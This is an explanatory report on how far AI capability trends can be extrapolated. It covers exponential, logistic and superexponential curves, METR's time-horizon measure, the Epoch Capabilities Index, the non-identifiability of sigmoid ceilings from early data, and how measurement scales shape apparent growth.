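# Forecasting AI capabilities from an early growth curve: how far trend extrapolation can be trusted

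## Growth curves and the measures of AI progress

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data and extending it to predict future values. Demographers use it to forecast populations, and chipmakers use it to forecast the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to measures of what AI systems can do, and for several years those measures have risen along curves that look exponential. Nobody knows how long this growth will last, so a forecast depends heavily on which family of curves the forecaster fits and on what the vertical axis measures.

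### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. In symbols,

y = A·exp(kt),

where t is time, A is the value at t = 0, k is the growth rate, and exp stands for powers of the number e, about 2.718. The doubling time T is the wait until exp(kT) equals 2, which gives T = ln 2/k, or roughly 0.69/k. Neither A nor t appears in that result, so going from 1 to 2 takes exactly as long as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

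Modest differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth within a few years. A quantity that doubles every four months grows 8-fold in one year and 512-fold in three. One that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in one year and 35-fold in three.

Taking logarithms of both sides of y = Ae^(kt) gives ln y = ln A + kt, a straight line with slope k. An exponential therefore appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. Equal distances on that axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 2 minutes is as tall as the step from 8 hours to 16. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and multiplying the whole series by a constant moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

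### Growth with a ceiling

A colony of bacteria in a dish doubles steadily until food runs short. Curves of this type, which first accelerate and then slow towards a ceiling, are sigmoids, and the commonest of them is the logistic curve. It obeys the equation

y' = k(1 − y/L)y,

where y' is the rate at which y changes, L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate the quantity would have with unlimited room. The bracket is the share of the ceiling still unused. At 1% of the ceiling the curve grows at 99% of its full rate, and hardly anyone could tell it from an exponential. Halfway up, it grows at half that rate; near the top it barely grows at all.

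The halfway mark of a logistic curve is also its inflection point, where absolute gains per month peak and then begin to shrink. Percentage growth has been falling from the start and is now half its initial rate. On a logarithmic scale, the curve starts out almost straight and bends gradually towards the horizontal, with no distinctive feature at the inflection point. An exponential that had matched the curve from the beginning would be exactly twice as high at that point.

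Some measures of AI progress have a known ceiling. *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, compares the work of AI models with that of human professionals and reports the result as a percentage. The Substack essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines an exponential curve that the management professor Ethan Mollick fitted to five of these scores. The curve had a doubling time of 237 days and stood at 87% on March 5, so it would have passed 100% around April 21. By summer it would have had models beating the experts 110% of the time, which is impossible. The essay concludes that a logistic curve suits percentage scores better, and in the long run this must be true of the scores. But the 100% limit belongs to the test, and a model that reaches it may still have much room to improve on harder work.

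### Growth that steepens

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises, so that doubling times shorten and the line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards. The textbook case is the hyperbola y = C/(S − t), in which every doubling takes half as long as the one before and the value becomes infinite at the finite date S. Milder versions also become infinite at a finite date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 80 months. No real quantity can follow such a curve to its end, so a superexponential, like an exponential, can describe only a limited period. A single rise in speed is not enough to show that growth is superexponential. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR found that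 an internal capability index at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That result is equally compatible with a trend that keeps steepening and with a straight line that has one kink in it.

### What "the base of the curve" can mean

People who expect great changes from AI often say that the present is "at the base of an exponential", meaning the flat-looking part of the curve just before it rises steeply. In mathematics, the base is the number raised to a power, such as the 2 in 2^t. Its choice is a matter of convenience, because any exponential can be rewritten with any other base above 1 by adjusting k.

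A pure exponential has no particular point where it starts to rise steeply. Shifting A·exp(kt) along the time axis by s gives A·exp(k(t + s)), which is the original curve multiplied by the constant exp(ks). Rescaling the vertical axis cancels that constant. On a chart with a linear vertical axis, the bend therefore appears near the right-hand edge wherever the chart ends, and an observer in any year sees a flat past and a steep future.

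A position on a growth curve can therefore be called early only relative to something outside the curve, such as a ceiling. A logistic curve is early at 1% of its ceiling, L, when more than six of its initial doubling times remain before the inflection point, but not at 40%. A curve's runway is the growth still available before the ceiling slows it.

"Early" can also be measured against a threshold, some level M at which the consequences change, such as the point at which an AI could take over a month-long project. The time until an exponential reaches M is ln(M/y)/k, or log₂(M/y) doublings, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the ceiling, as long as the ceiling is well above M. A technology may be far below its ceiling but only a year from the threshold that concerns a government, or it may level off before reaching that threshold.

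### METR's time horizon

Much of the debate over AI trends refers to one chart, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the agent should complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. The horizon is therefore expressed in minutes or hours of skilled human work, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, considers the measure valuable because it is easy to interpret. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the answers.

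A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works unattended. On tasks that it completes, an agent is typically several times faster than a person. The chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer with little background on the project. The horizon also depends on the field. In a note, one of the method's main authors at METR estimates that it is 40 to 100 times lower for tasks in which the AI has to operate a computer by sight.

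*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the series for lay readers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Its confidence interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and few harder ones remained to set an upper bound.

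The original study set a threshold of one working month, or 167 hours, and its straight-line extrapolation reached that level in 2030. A 12-hour horizon is 3.8 doublings below the threshold. At METR's long-run pace of one doubling every six to seven months, models would reach the threshold in early 2028. This date is earlier because recent models are above the old line, though the interval for Opus 4.6 is too wide to tell by how much. Estimates based only on recent models give shorter doubling times and even earlier dates.

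In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next assessment, was published on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models' judgment was weaker. They designed new evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

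How far these hours carry over to ordinary work is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared horizons at 80% reliability with figures from inside two AI companies. Models there succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from the benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If that ratio were constant, the line on a logarithmic chart would be about five doublings lower with the same slope, and every threshold would be delayed by the same period. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which is a more serious problem because the slope would then be wrong too, and the delay would be longer for more distant forecasts.

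### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes the other recurring series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, it combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time, so it does not depend on one set of tasks. The ECI is measured in points, which have no everyday meaning as hours of work do, so a score is informative only when compared with other scores.

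Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five ECI points. A gain of ten points would then correspond to a time horizon four times as long. Steady growth in ECI points therefore corresponds to exponential growth in hours, so an ECI chart with a linear axis is comparable to a time-horizon chart with a logarithmic one. The rule comes from one sample of models, and Naam himself objects to the task lengths that forecasters derive from it.

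On November 11, 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That score was above the trend that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had followed before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores from different editions of the index may not be directly comparable, because Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates them. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a new statistical model with better-founded estimates of uncertainty.

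### One past, three futures

METR fits an exponential to its series. It reports that, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, the exponential matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. While no slowdown is visible, the data don't show where a logistic curve would level off. This is a good reason to describe past progress with an exponential, but not necessarily a reason to trust the extrapolation, as a made-up example shows.

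Suppose a time horizon is 16 hours today. The exponential in the table doubles every four months. The logistic curve starts with the same doubling time but has a ceiling of 500 hours, about three months of one person's work. In the superexponential, the next doubling takes three and a half months, and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before.

| | Exponential | Logistic | Superexponential |
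|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 18 minutes |
| One year ago | 2 hours | 2 hours 3 minutes | 1 hour 53 minutes |
| Today | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| In one year | 128 hours | 105 hours | 203 hours |
| In two years | 1,024 hours | 340 hours | about 4,700 hours |
| In ten years | 17 billion hours | 500 hours | no value: infinite after 5 years 10 months |

Over the past two years, the three curves never differ by more than about a fifth. According to METR, error bars on real time horizons have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, which is too imprecise to distinguish the curves. A year from now, the highest and lowest values still differ only by a factor of two, so a single new model might not be enough to distinguish them either. In two years, the values differ by a factor of almost 14.

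The choice of curve is one of several sources of error in a forecast for next year, but it almost entirely determines a forecast for the next decade. By then, the logistic curve has levelled off at tasks that take three months of work, while the exponential has passed eight million years, which is hardly a meaningful length for a task. Planners therefore need evidence, beyond the points already on the chart, that could show which curve AI is on before the three visibly diverge.

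## Why early data do not show where growth will stop

A forecaster can estimate the ceiling of a growing series by fitting a sigmoid to it, and the curve usually fits the data well. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, argue that the estimated ceiling is still unreliable unless the data already extend past the inflection point. More careful measurement helps less than one might expect, because early data contain little or no information about whatever will end the growth.

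### The damping term

Sandberg and colleagues write growth as

y' = k·H(y)·y,

where k is the initial growth rate and H is the damping term, a function that equals 1 when y is close to zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling L. The percentage growth rate at any level is k·H, so H = 0.8 means that growth has lost a fifth of its initial speed. In the logistic curve, H falls along a straight line: H = 1 − y/L. Other sigmoids have damping terms of other shapes, and the paper proves that every sigmoid with an exponential beginning has an equation of this form. The inflection point comes where H(y)·y is largest, which is half the ceiling for a logistic curve but may be elsewhere for others.

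While y is small, H is close to 1, so early data can give a good estimate of k. Rearranging the equation gives H = y'/(ky), so a forecaster can measure damping only at levels the series has already reached. The ceiling is the level where H reaches zero. To estimate it from early data, a forecaster has to assume a shape for the rest of H, and that assumption largely determines the estimate.

*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, the blog post that preceded the paper, illustrates this with the spread of a new product. Marketing textbooks divide buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. The first sales are all to innovators and early adopters. If the other groups behave differently, early sales figures contain no information about total sales or about the inflection point, which falls between the early and late majorities.

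Richards' curve, a family of growth curves that *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023) applies to tumours, shows how much the shape matters. For α of 1 or more, its damping term is 1 − (y/L)^α, where y is the current level and L is the ceiling. Setting α = 1 gives the logistic curve, and very large values give exponential growth that stops abruptly at the ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by 10% if α is 1, by 1% if α is 2 and by 0.01% if α is 4.

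As α approaches zero, with the growth rate rescaled, the family becomes the Gompertz curve, which has no exponential phase. Its percentage growth rate falls by the same amount with every doubling, so the curve bends from the start on a logarithmic chart. METR's time horizons rose by about ten and a half doublings between GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If they followed a Gompertz curve with a ceiling another ten and a half doublings higher, their growth rate would have halved over that period, but estimates from recent models suggest that it has risen. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore evidence against sigmoids that slow from the start, but much weaker evidence against those that slow only later.

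### Identical curves with different ceilings

Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which early data are no help at all. Let

H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L),

meaning whichever of the two values is smaller. Below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H stays at exactly 1 and the curve is a pure exponential. Damping begins at L/2 and brings growth to a halt at L. The inflection point also falls at L/2, so the curve has not slowed at all before it arrives.

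They plot four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Each follows the same exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, so all four coincide up to a level of 0.25, where the lowest begins to flatten. An observer who has seen the series only up to 0.2 cannot tell whether it will end at 0.5 or at 5, even with infinitely many error-free measurements.

This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data could not determine the ceiling even in principle. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, distinguish structural from practical identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited perfect data would give it a unique value. Practical identifiability depends on the amount of data, the level of noise and what the forecaster already knows. More or better measurements can fix a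 practical failure, but a structural one may require a different model.

Sandberg and colleagues defend damping terms with a sharp corner, which look contrived, as crude approximations to many real cases. A resource that doesn't slow growth until it runs out would produce something close to one. They also show the same behaviour in a simulated epidemic with no explicit damping term. The population is split into groups of 10% and 90%, each with its own level of immunity and incubation period. In one version, 80% of the larger group is immune. In the other, its members take ten days to become infectious. The two case curves are the same for 18 days and then diverge sharply, so any forecast based on the case counts from that period would have been the same for both.

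### The logistic curve and measurement error

If the forecaster knows that the process is logistic, the equation has three unknowns (the growth rate, the ceiling and the starting value), and three error-free measurements determine all of them. With noisy measurements, the ceiling may be only weakly identifiable, meaning that a wide range of values fits about equally well.

How weakly depends on how far the curve has departed from an exponential. Let E be the exponential that matches the logistic curve in the distant past. The solution of the logistic equation satisfies

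1/y = 1/E + 1/L,

and multiplying through by y gives

(E − y)/E = y/L.

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below its matching exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential. The table applies this to a series whose doubling time started at four months.

| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Time to the inflection point |
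|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 20% | 20% | 5 months | 8 months |
| 33% | 33% | 6 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | none |

METR's error bars span about a factor of two either way, so one AI model's result cannot reveal a gap of 5% or 20% between the exponential and logistic curves. The logistic value doesn't reach the edge of the error bar until the inflection point, where it is half the exponential value.

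Averaging over several models helps if their errors are independent. If the error bars are 95% intervals, about ten models near the 20% mark would reveal the gap there. A 5% gap would take about 180 models. Both figures assume that the forecaster knows the exponential exactly, but it has to be estimated from the same data. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that the task is to tell apart two exponentials with almost the same exponent, and a slightly lower estimate of k can be mistaken for slight damping.

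The same equation shows that today's value depends little on the ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, doubling the ceiling would raise today's value by 2.6%. Removing the ceiling altogether would raise it by 5.3%, so no higher ceiling would change it by more than that. Sandberg and colleagues cite a formal analysis of a sigmoid model which likewise found that early data are sensitive to the growth rate and largely insensitive to the ceiling, and that the reverse is true after the inflection point.

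### The level is less certain than the date

Large errors in the estimated ceiling produce much smaller errors in the predicted date of the slowdown. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point when the exponential that matches its early growth reaches the ceiling, L. Raising the ceiling tenfold therefore delays the inflection point by the time the exponential takes to grow tenfold, which is log₂10, or 3.3 doublings. That is 13 months if the doubling time is four months, and 23 months if it is seven.

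If the time horizon is again 16 hours and initially doubles every four months, growth passes its inflection point in about 20 months with a ceiling of 500 hours, 33 months with a ceiling of 5,000 hours (two and a half years of one person's work), and 46 months with a ceiling of 50,000 hours (25 years of work). Raising the ceiling by a factor of 100 thus delays the inflection point by little more than two years. The shape of the damping can matter less than the height of the ceiling. The curve with the sharp corner reaches its inflection point one doubling time, or four months, earlier than a logistic curve with the same ceiling.

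Someone who only needs to know roughly when growth will slow can thus tolerate a poor estimate of the ceiling. Estimating the ceiling from the date of the slowdown is much harder. If task length doubles every four months, even a forecaster who could date the inflection point to within a year would be left with an eightfold range of ceilings. In this example, the system could level off at tasks lasting anywhere from three months to two years.

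### Fits that keep finding a slowdown in the present

Sandberg and colleagues simulated an outbreak in which individual people infect one another, and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases as the outbreak grew. Until the true inflection point, at around day 20, the fits kept placing the inflection point near the day of the forecast, so each new forecast put the slowdown a little later. Forecasters have repeatedly made the same mistake with peak oil and Covid-19.

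Early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level, which for a logistic curve puts the inflection point at the present. Sandberg and colleagues think this is reasonable in a sense, because twice the current value is a natural best guess when the current value is the only known scale and nothing favours one order of magnitude over another. (The same reasoning applied to lifespans gives Lindy's law, by which something of unknown lifespan has a median remaining life equal to its present age.) But they add that a sigmoid spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so the halfway point is the least likely place to find it.

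Theodore Modis reached a similar conclusion from practice, after fitting what he estimates were 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves to historical data over 22 years. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), he writes that whatever program one uses, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that larger errors in the data make this worse.

Sandberg and colleagues also measured the bias in a small experiment. They took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1, and sampled it at five equally spaced times before the inflection point, the last when the curve had reached 27% of its ceiling. They added random noise to each value, with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than the first three values. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, starting with every value between 0 and 2 equally likely, and repeated the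 procedure 500 times. The mean estimate was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the mean was 1.04 and the standard deviation 0.19.

In the second result, knowing the growth rate, k, brings the average estimate closer to the truth, which they present as a gain. But the range from 0 to 2 is centred on the right answer, so someone who ignored the data and named the middle of the range would have been exactly right every time. The estimates are also more scattered when the growth rate is known. If the standard deviations describe the spread between repetitions, the typical error of a single estimate, counting both bias and scatter, is about 0.18 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it. The experiment is decent evidence that fits err on the low side, but it hardly shows that knowing k makes an individual forecast more accurate.

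Its noise also differs from that in most AI data. Its errors have a fixed size, so they overwhelm the smallest values, whereas METR's error bars are roughly proportional to the horizon. Sandberg and colleagues note that proportional noise does less damage to estimates of damping.

Visible slowing doesn't guarantee that growth will stop either. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) analysed a model of an epidemic under lockdown. If the lockdown is strict enough, infections fall below the exponential trend, peak and decline. If it is slightly too weak, they fall below the trend in much the same way but then grow exponentially again, with a longer doubling time. While growth is slowing, the two cases can be hard to tell apart. Castro and colleagues also fitted the model to the growth phase of complete, noise-free data that they had generated themselves. The possible futures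 still varied widely, and adding more data points did not always narrow the range.

### Choosing a curve by how well it fits

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, tested how well forecasters can choose a growth curve by trying several types and keeping the one that best fits the data. They sorted 29 models from the forecasting literature into three classes by when the inflection point occurs, then applied them to simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. Identifying a plausible class was easier than identifying the best model. In a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, Meade and Islam warn that measures of fit alone are an inadequate guide. They recommend combining the forecasts of several models, because the combined forecasts tended to do better than those of individual models.

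A curve can fit early data very closely and still be an unreliable guide to where growth will stop. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French case numbers from March 2020, varying the first and last days included. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. Yet leaving out the most recent days changed the fitted curves considerably, and much more than leaving out the earliest days did.

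The most optimistic evidence comes from Modis and Alain Debecker, who fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data with random noise. By their rule of thumb in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994), the ceiling will be uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. In a 2007 article, Modis gives the confidence as 95%.

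These figures are useful when the process is known to be logistic and at least half complete. A forecaster at an early stage knows neither, and whether the curve is half complete is the question in dispute. The forecaster also lacks that precision, since an error of a factor of two is far larger than 10%. In a section of the review *Forecasting* by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), Modis reports that some people trust no estimate of a ceiling made before the midpoint. He offers the simulations as a way to quantify the uncertainty, which they do for a true logistic curve.

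Sigmoid forecasts have a respectable record in some fields. In *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, Meade and Islam (2001) reviewed work on how new products spread and concluded that forecasts which estimate a fixed saturation level from the data are a difficult benchmark to beat, and that simpler models tend to do better than complex ones. But markets for products such as telephones have a limited number of possible buyers, so a fixed ceiling is plausible before anyone fits a curve. The length of task that an AI can complete has no comparable countable limit.

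### What outside knowledge can add

Sandberg and colleagues see knowledge of the process itself as the main remedy. The growth rate is one example, but their experiment suggests that knowing it does little by itself to improve a single estimate, and early data often provide it anyway.

Knowing the ceiling, L, helps much more. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%. With L fixed, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* suggests first drawing the exponential up to the ceiling, then making an informed guess at how far the turning point will lag behind that curve. But an upper limit may be much higher than the level at which growth stops. In the simplest epidemic models, a population reaches herd immunity once P(1 − 1/R₀) people have been infected, where P is the population and R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. The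 number of active cases then begins to fall, and the outbreak ends with a total somewhere between that threshold and P. Estimates of R₀ are poor early in a new epidemic, when a forecast would be most valuable.

Some forecasters treat predictions as reliable once a series passes a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues accept this rule of thumb only when the ceiling comes from independent evidence. If the ceiling comes from the same fit as the predictions, an estimate that is far too low will make the series appear to have passed a third of its ceiling when it hasn't.

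Symmetry helps a forecaster only once the curve has reached its inflection point. If H(y)·y is symmetrical, as it is for the logistic curve, the second half of the sigmoid is the first half rotated 180 degrees, and the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point. A forecaster who has seen the inflection point can work out the rest of the curve. Without symmetry, seeing the inflection point is not enough to determine the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues draw four curves that are identical up to an inflection point at 0.5, after which damping strengthens at different rates, and their ceilings range from 1 down to about 0.67.

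### The fitted ceiling as a lower bound

Because fits underestimate the ceiling, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound on the true one. Modis corrects for the same bias by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling, which usually comes from giving the latest points more weight. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, though he notes that this was within the expected error.

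The rule describes a tendency and is sometimes wrong. If the estimates in the five-point experiment with an unknown growth rate were normally distributed, about one in five would have exceeded the true ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues restrict the rule to processes in which damping grows at least in proportion to y. Where damping is likely to grow quickly as soon as y rises above zero, they would treat the fitted ceiling as an upper bound.

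Their own sharp-corner example shows that this restriction is not enough. Below L/2 the data are perfectly exponential, so a logistic curve fitted to error-free values would put the ceiling at infinity, even though the true ceiling might be only just over twice the current level. The rule depends on noise making growth look damped. When the data are accurate and damping comes late, the estimated ceiling is too high instead.

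If a process is known to be logistic, the size of its gap below the exponential gives a firmer lower bound on the ceiling. If the data rule out a gap larger than a fraction s, the current value y is at most a fraction s of the ceiling L, so L is at least y/s. For a horizon of 16 hours, an error of a factor of two rules out only gaps larger than half, so the ceiling is at least 32 hours. If averaging over about ten models could rule out a gap of more than 20%, the bound would rise to 80 hours. If a process instead grows at full speed until it hits a hard limit, there is no gap before the limit and therefore no such bound.

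## How the choice of scale shapes the curve

So far, this report has taken the vertical axis as given. But an AI model's ability can't be measured directly, so someone has to choose a number to represent it, and that choice helps determine the shape of the curve. The same models' results can form a sigmoid on one axis, a straight line on another and an exponential on a third.

### Percentage scores near 100%

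Suppose a benchmark consists of equally hard questions, and the odds of a correct answer double every four months. Odds of 1 to 64 give a score of 1.5%. Eight months later, the odds are 1 to 16 and the score is 6%. Measured every eight months after that, the score is 20%, 50%, 80%, 94% and 98.5%. These scores lie on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, although the odds grow exponentially throughout and their logarithm rises in a straight line.

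Every step multiplies the odds by four, but the middle steps add 30 percentage points each and the last adds less than 5. Any ability that keeps rising through a test's range will produce some kind of sigmoid, and a mixture of easy and hard questions only stretches the curve out. Flattening near 100% therefore doesn't show that AI progress is slowing. A plateau at 60% would be more informative, because the test could still measure improvement there, though faulty questions can also hold scores down.

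A test is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to measure further progress. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves a series of short curves and no way to draw a long trend line.

### Scores of zero

Scores at the bottom of the scale can hide progress too. A model with one chance in 100,000 of correctly answering each of 100 questions will almost certainly score zero. A model with one chance in 1,000 will usually score zero as well, even though it is a hundred times as likely to answer any given question correctly. A run of zeros is therefore equally compatible with a curve that is about to rise sharply and one that will never do so.

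Epoch AI argues that trend extrapolation misses tasks that AI cannot yet do. A forecaster who extends existing curves will predict better performance on tasks where models already have some success, but no new abilities. In an example from Second Thoughts, someone with a chart of speech recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have predicted from it that reading comprehension scores would start to rise sharply after 2016. However, a score of zero on a task is no evidence that AI will soon be able to do it.

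### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) avoided both limits for a while by combining tests of very different difficulty on one scale, the time the tasks take people. Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. At the other end are five research engineering problems on which most human experts can make progress in eight hours. The estimate then takes five steps.

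1. METR times people. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, with the same instructions and automatic scoring that the AI will get. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.
2. Each AI model attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
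3. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results separately, giving less weight to each task in a large family. The curve describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and has nothing to do with growth over time.
4. The task length at which this curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. To obtain error bars, METR repeats the fit on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

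The curve in step 3 has the equation

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is. The horizon for any other success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is h(1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, so β is about 0.6 and the choice between the two success rates changes the headline figure tenfold.

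METR uses release dates only when it plots the results. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen note that nothing in the fit forces the horizons onto an exponential. They also found that repeated attempts add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are.

### From tasks solved to hours

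The suite's tasks range from one second to about 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, there would be about 14 tasks per doubling. If each model also solved every task up to a certain length and failed at all longer ones, a model that solved 14 more tasks (6% of the suite) than its predecessor would have twice the horizon. With a gain of 14 tasks every four months, the number of tasks solved would rise linearly, by 42 a year, but the horizon would grow exponentially, eightfold a year, because the count of tasks is converted into hours.

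If the same 228 tasks were instead spaced evenly by length in hours, there would be one for every eight minutes of task length. GPT-4, with its four-minute horizon, would score zero. A model with a 15-hour horizon would score 50%, and a successor with twice that horizon would score 100%. The chart would show a long flat stretch and then a sudden jump to the top, even though the models would be the same.

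In practice, the spacing is less regular, and models fail some short tasks while solving some long ones. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning engineering, which AI companies train their models for anyway, so the post argues that the trend is unlikely to generalise. A model's horizon can rise faster than its skill at other work even if the company isn't aiming at METR's chart.

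### Whether capability has a unit

In an August 2026 essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis raised a more basic objection, that capability has no natural unit. A test can rank models, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart they are. Three successive models could score 1, 2 and 3 on one scale, 1, 10 and 100 on another, and 1, 1.9 and 2 on a third. All three scales rank the models in the same order, but progress is steady on the first, exponential on the second and levelling off on the third. Length doesn't have this problem because laying two equal rods end to end shows what twice the length means, whereas no comparable operation adds one ability to another.

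METR measures AI capability in a unit taken from human work. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A doubling on this scale has a meaning outside the test, because an employer who pays by the hour pays twice as much for two hours as for one. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical essay, describes the hope that the horizon could measure roughly any model on roughly any task. Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile Framework in education as an earlier attempt to tie a unitless test, in that case of reading ability, to an external scale.

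METR's reply depends on human time being a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian say it is for METR's software tasks, but they point to two studies where it was not. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues found human time to be a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The reply therefore holds for software work but doesn't answer the objection about ability in general. Hours are a reasonable unit for the software labour that a model can replace, and exponential growth in those hours is a real finding, but it doesn't follow that some underlying quantity called capability is growing exponentially. The scale also has no upper limit, so an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. Some forecasters treat this as a reason to expect superexponential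 growth.

### Equal multiples of time as unequal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by the same factor, about 1.5 for Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. They let the data determine the shape of the curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, rather than assuming a straight line.

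The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. For an AI, tasks that take a person half an hour were on average hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

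Their two statistical models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. It was largest for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest AI models, so the flat stretch has little effect on recent horizons.

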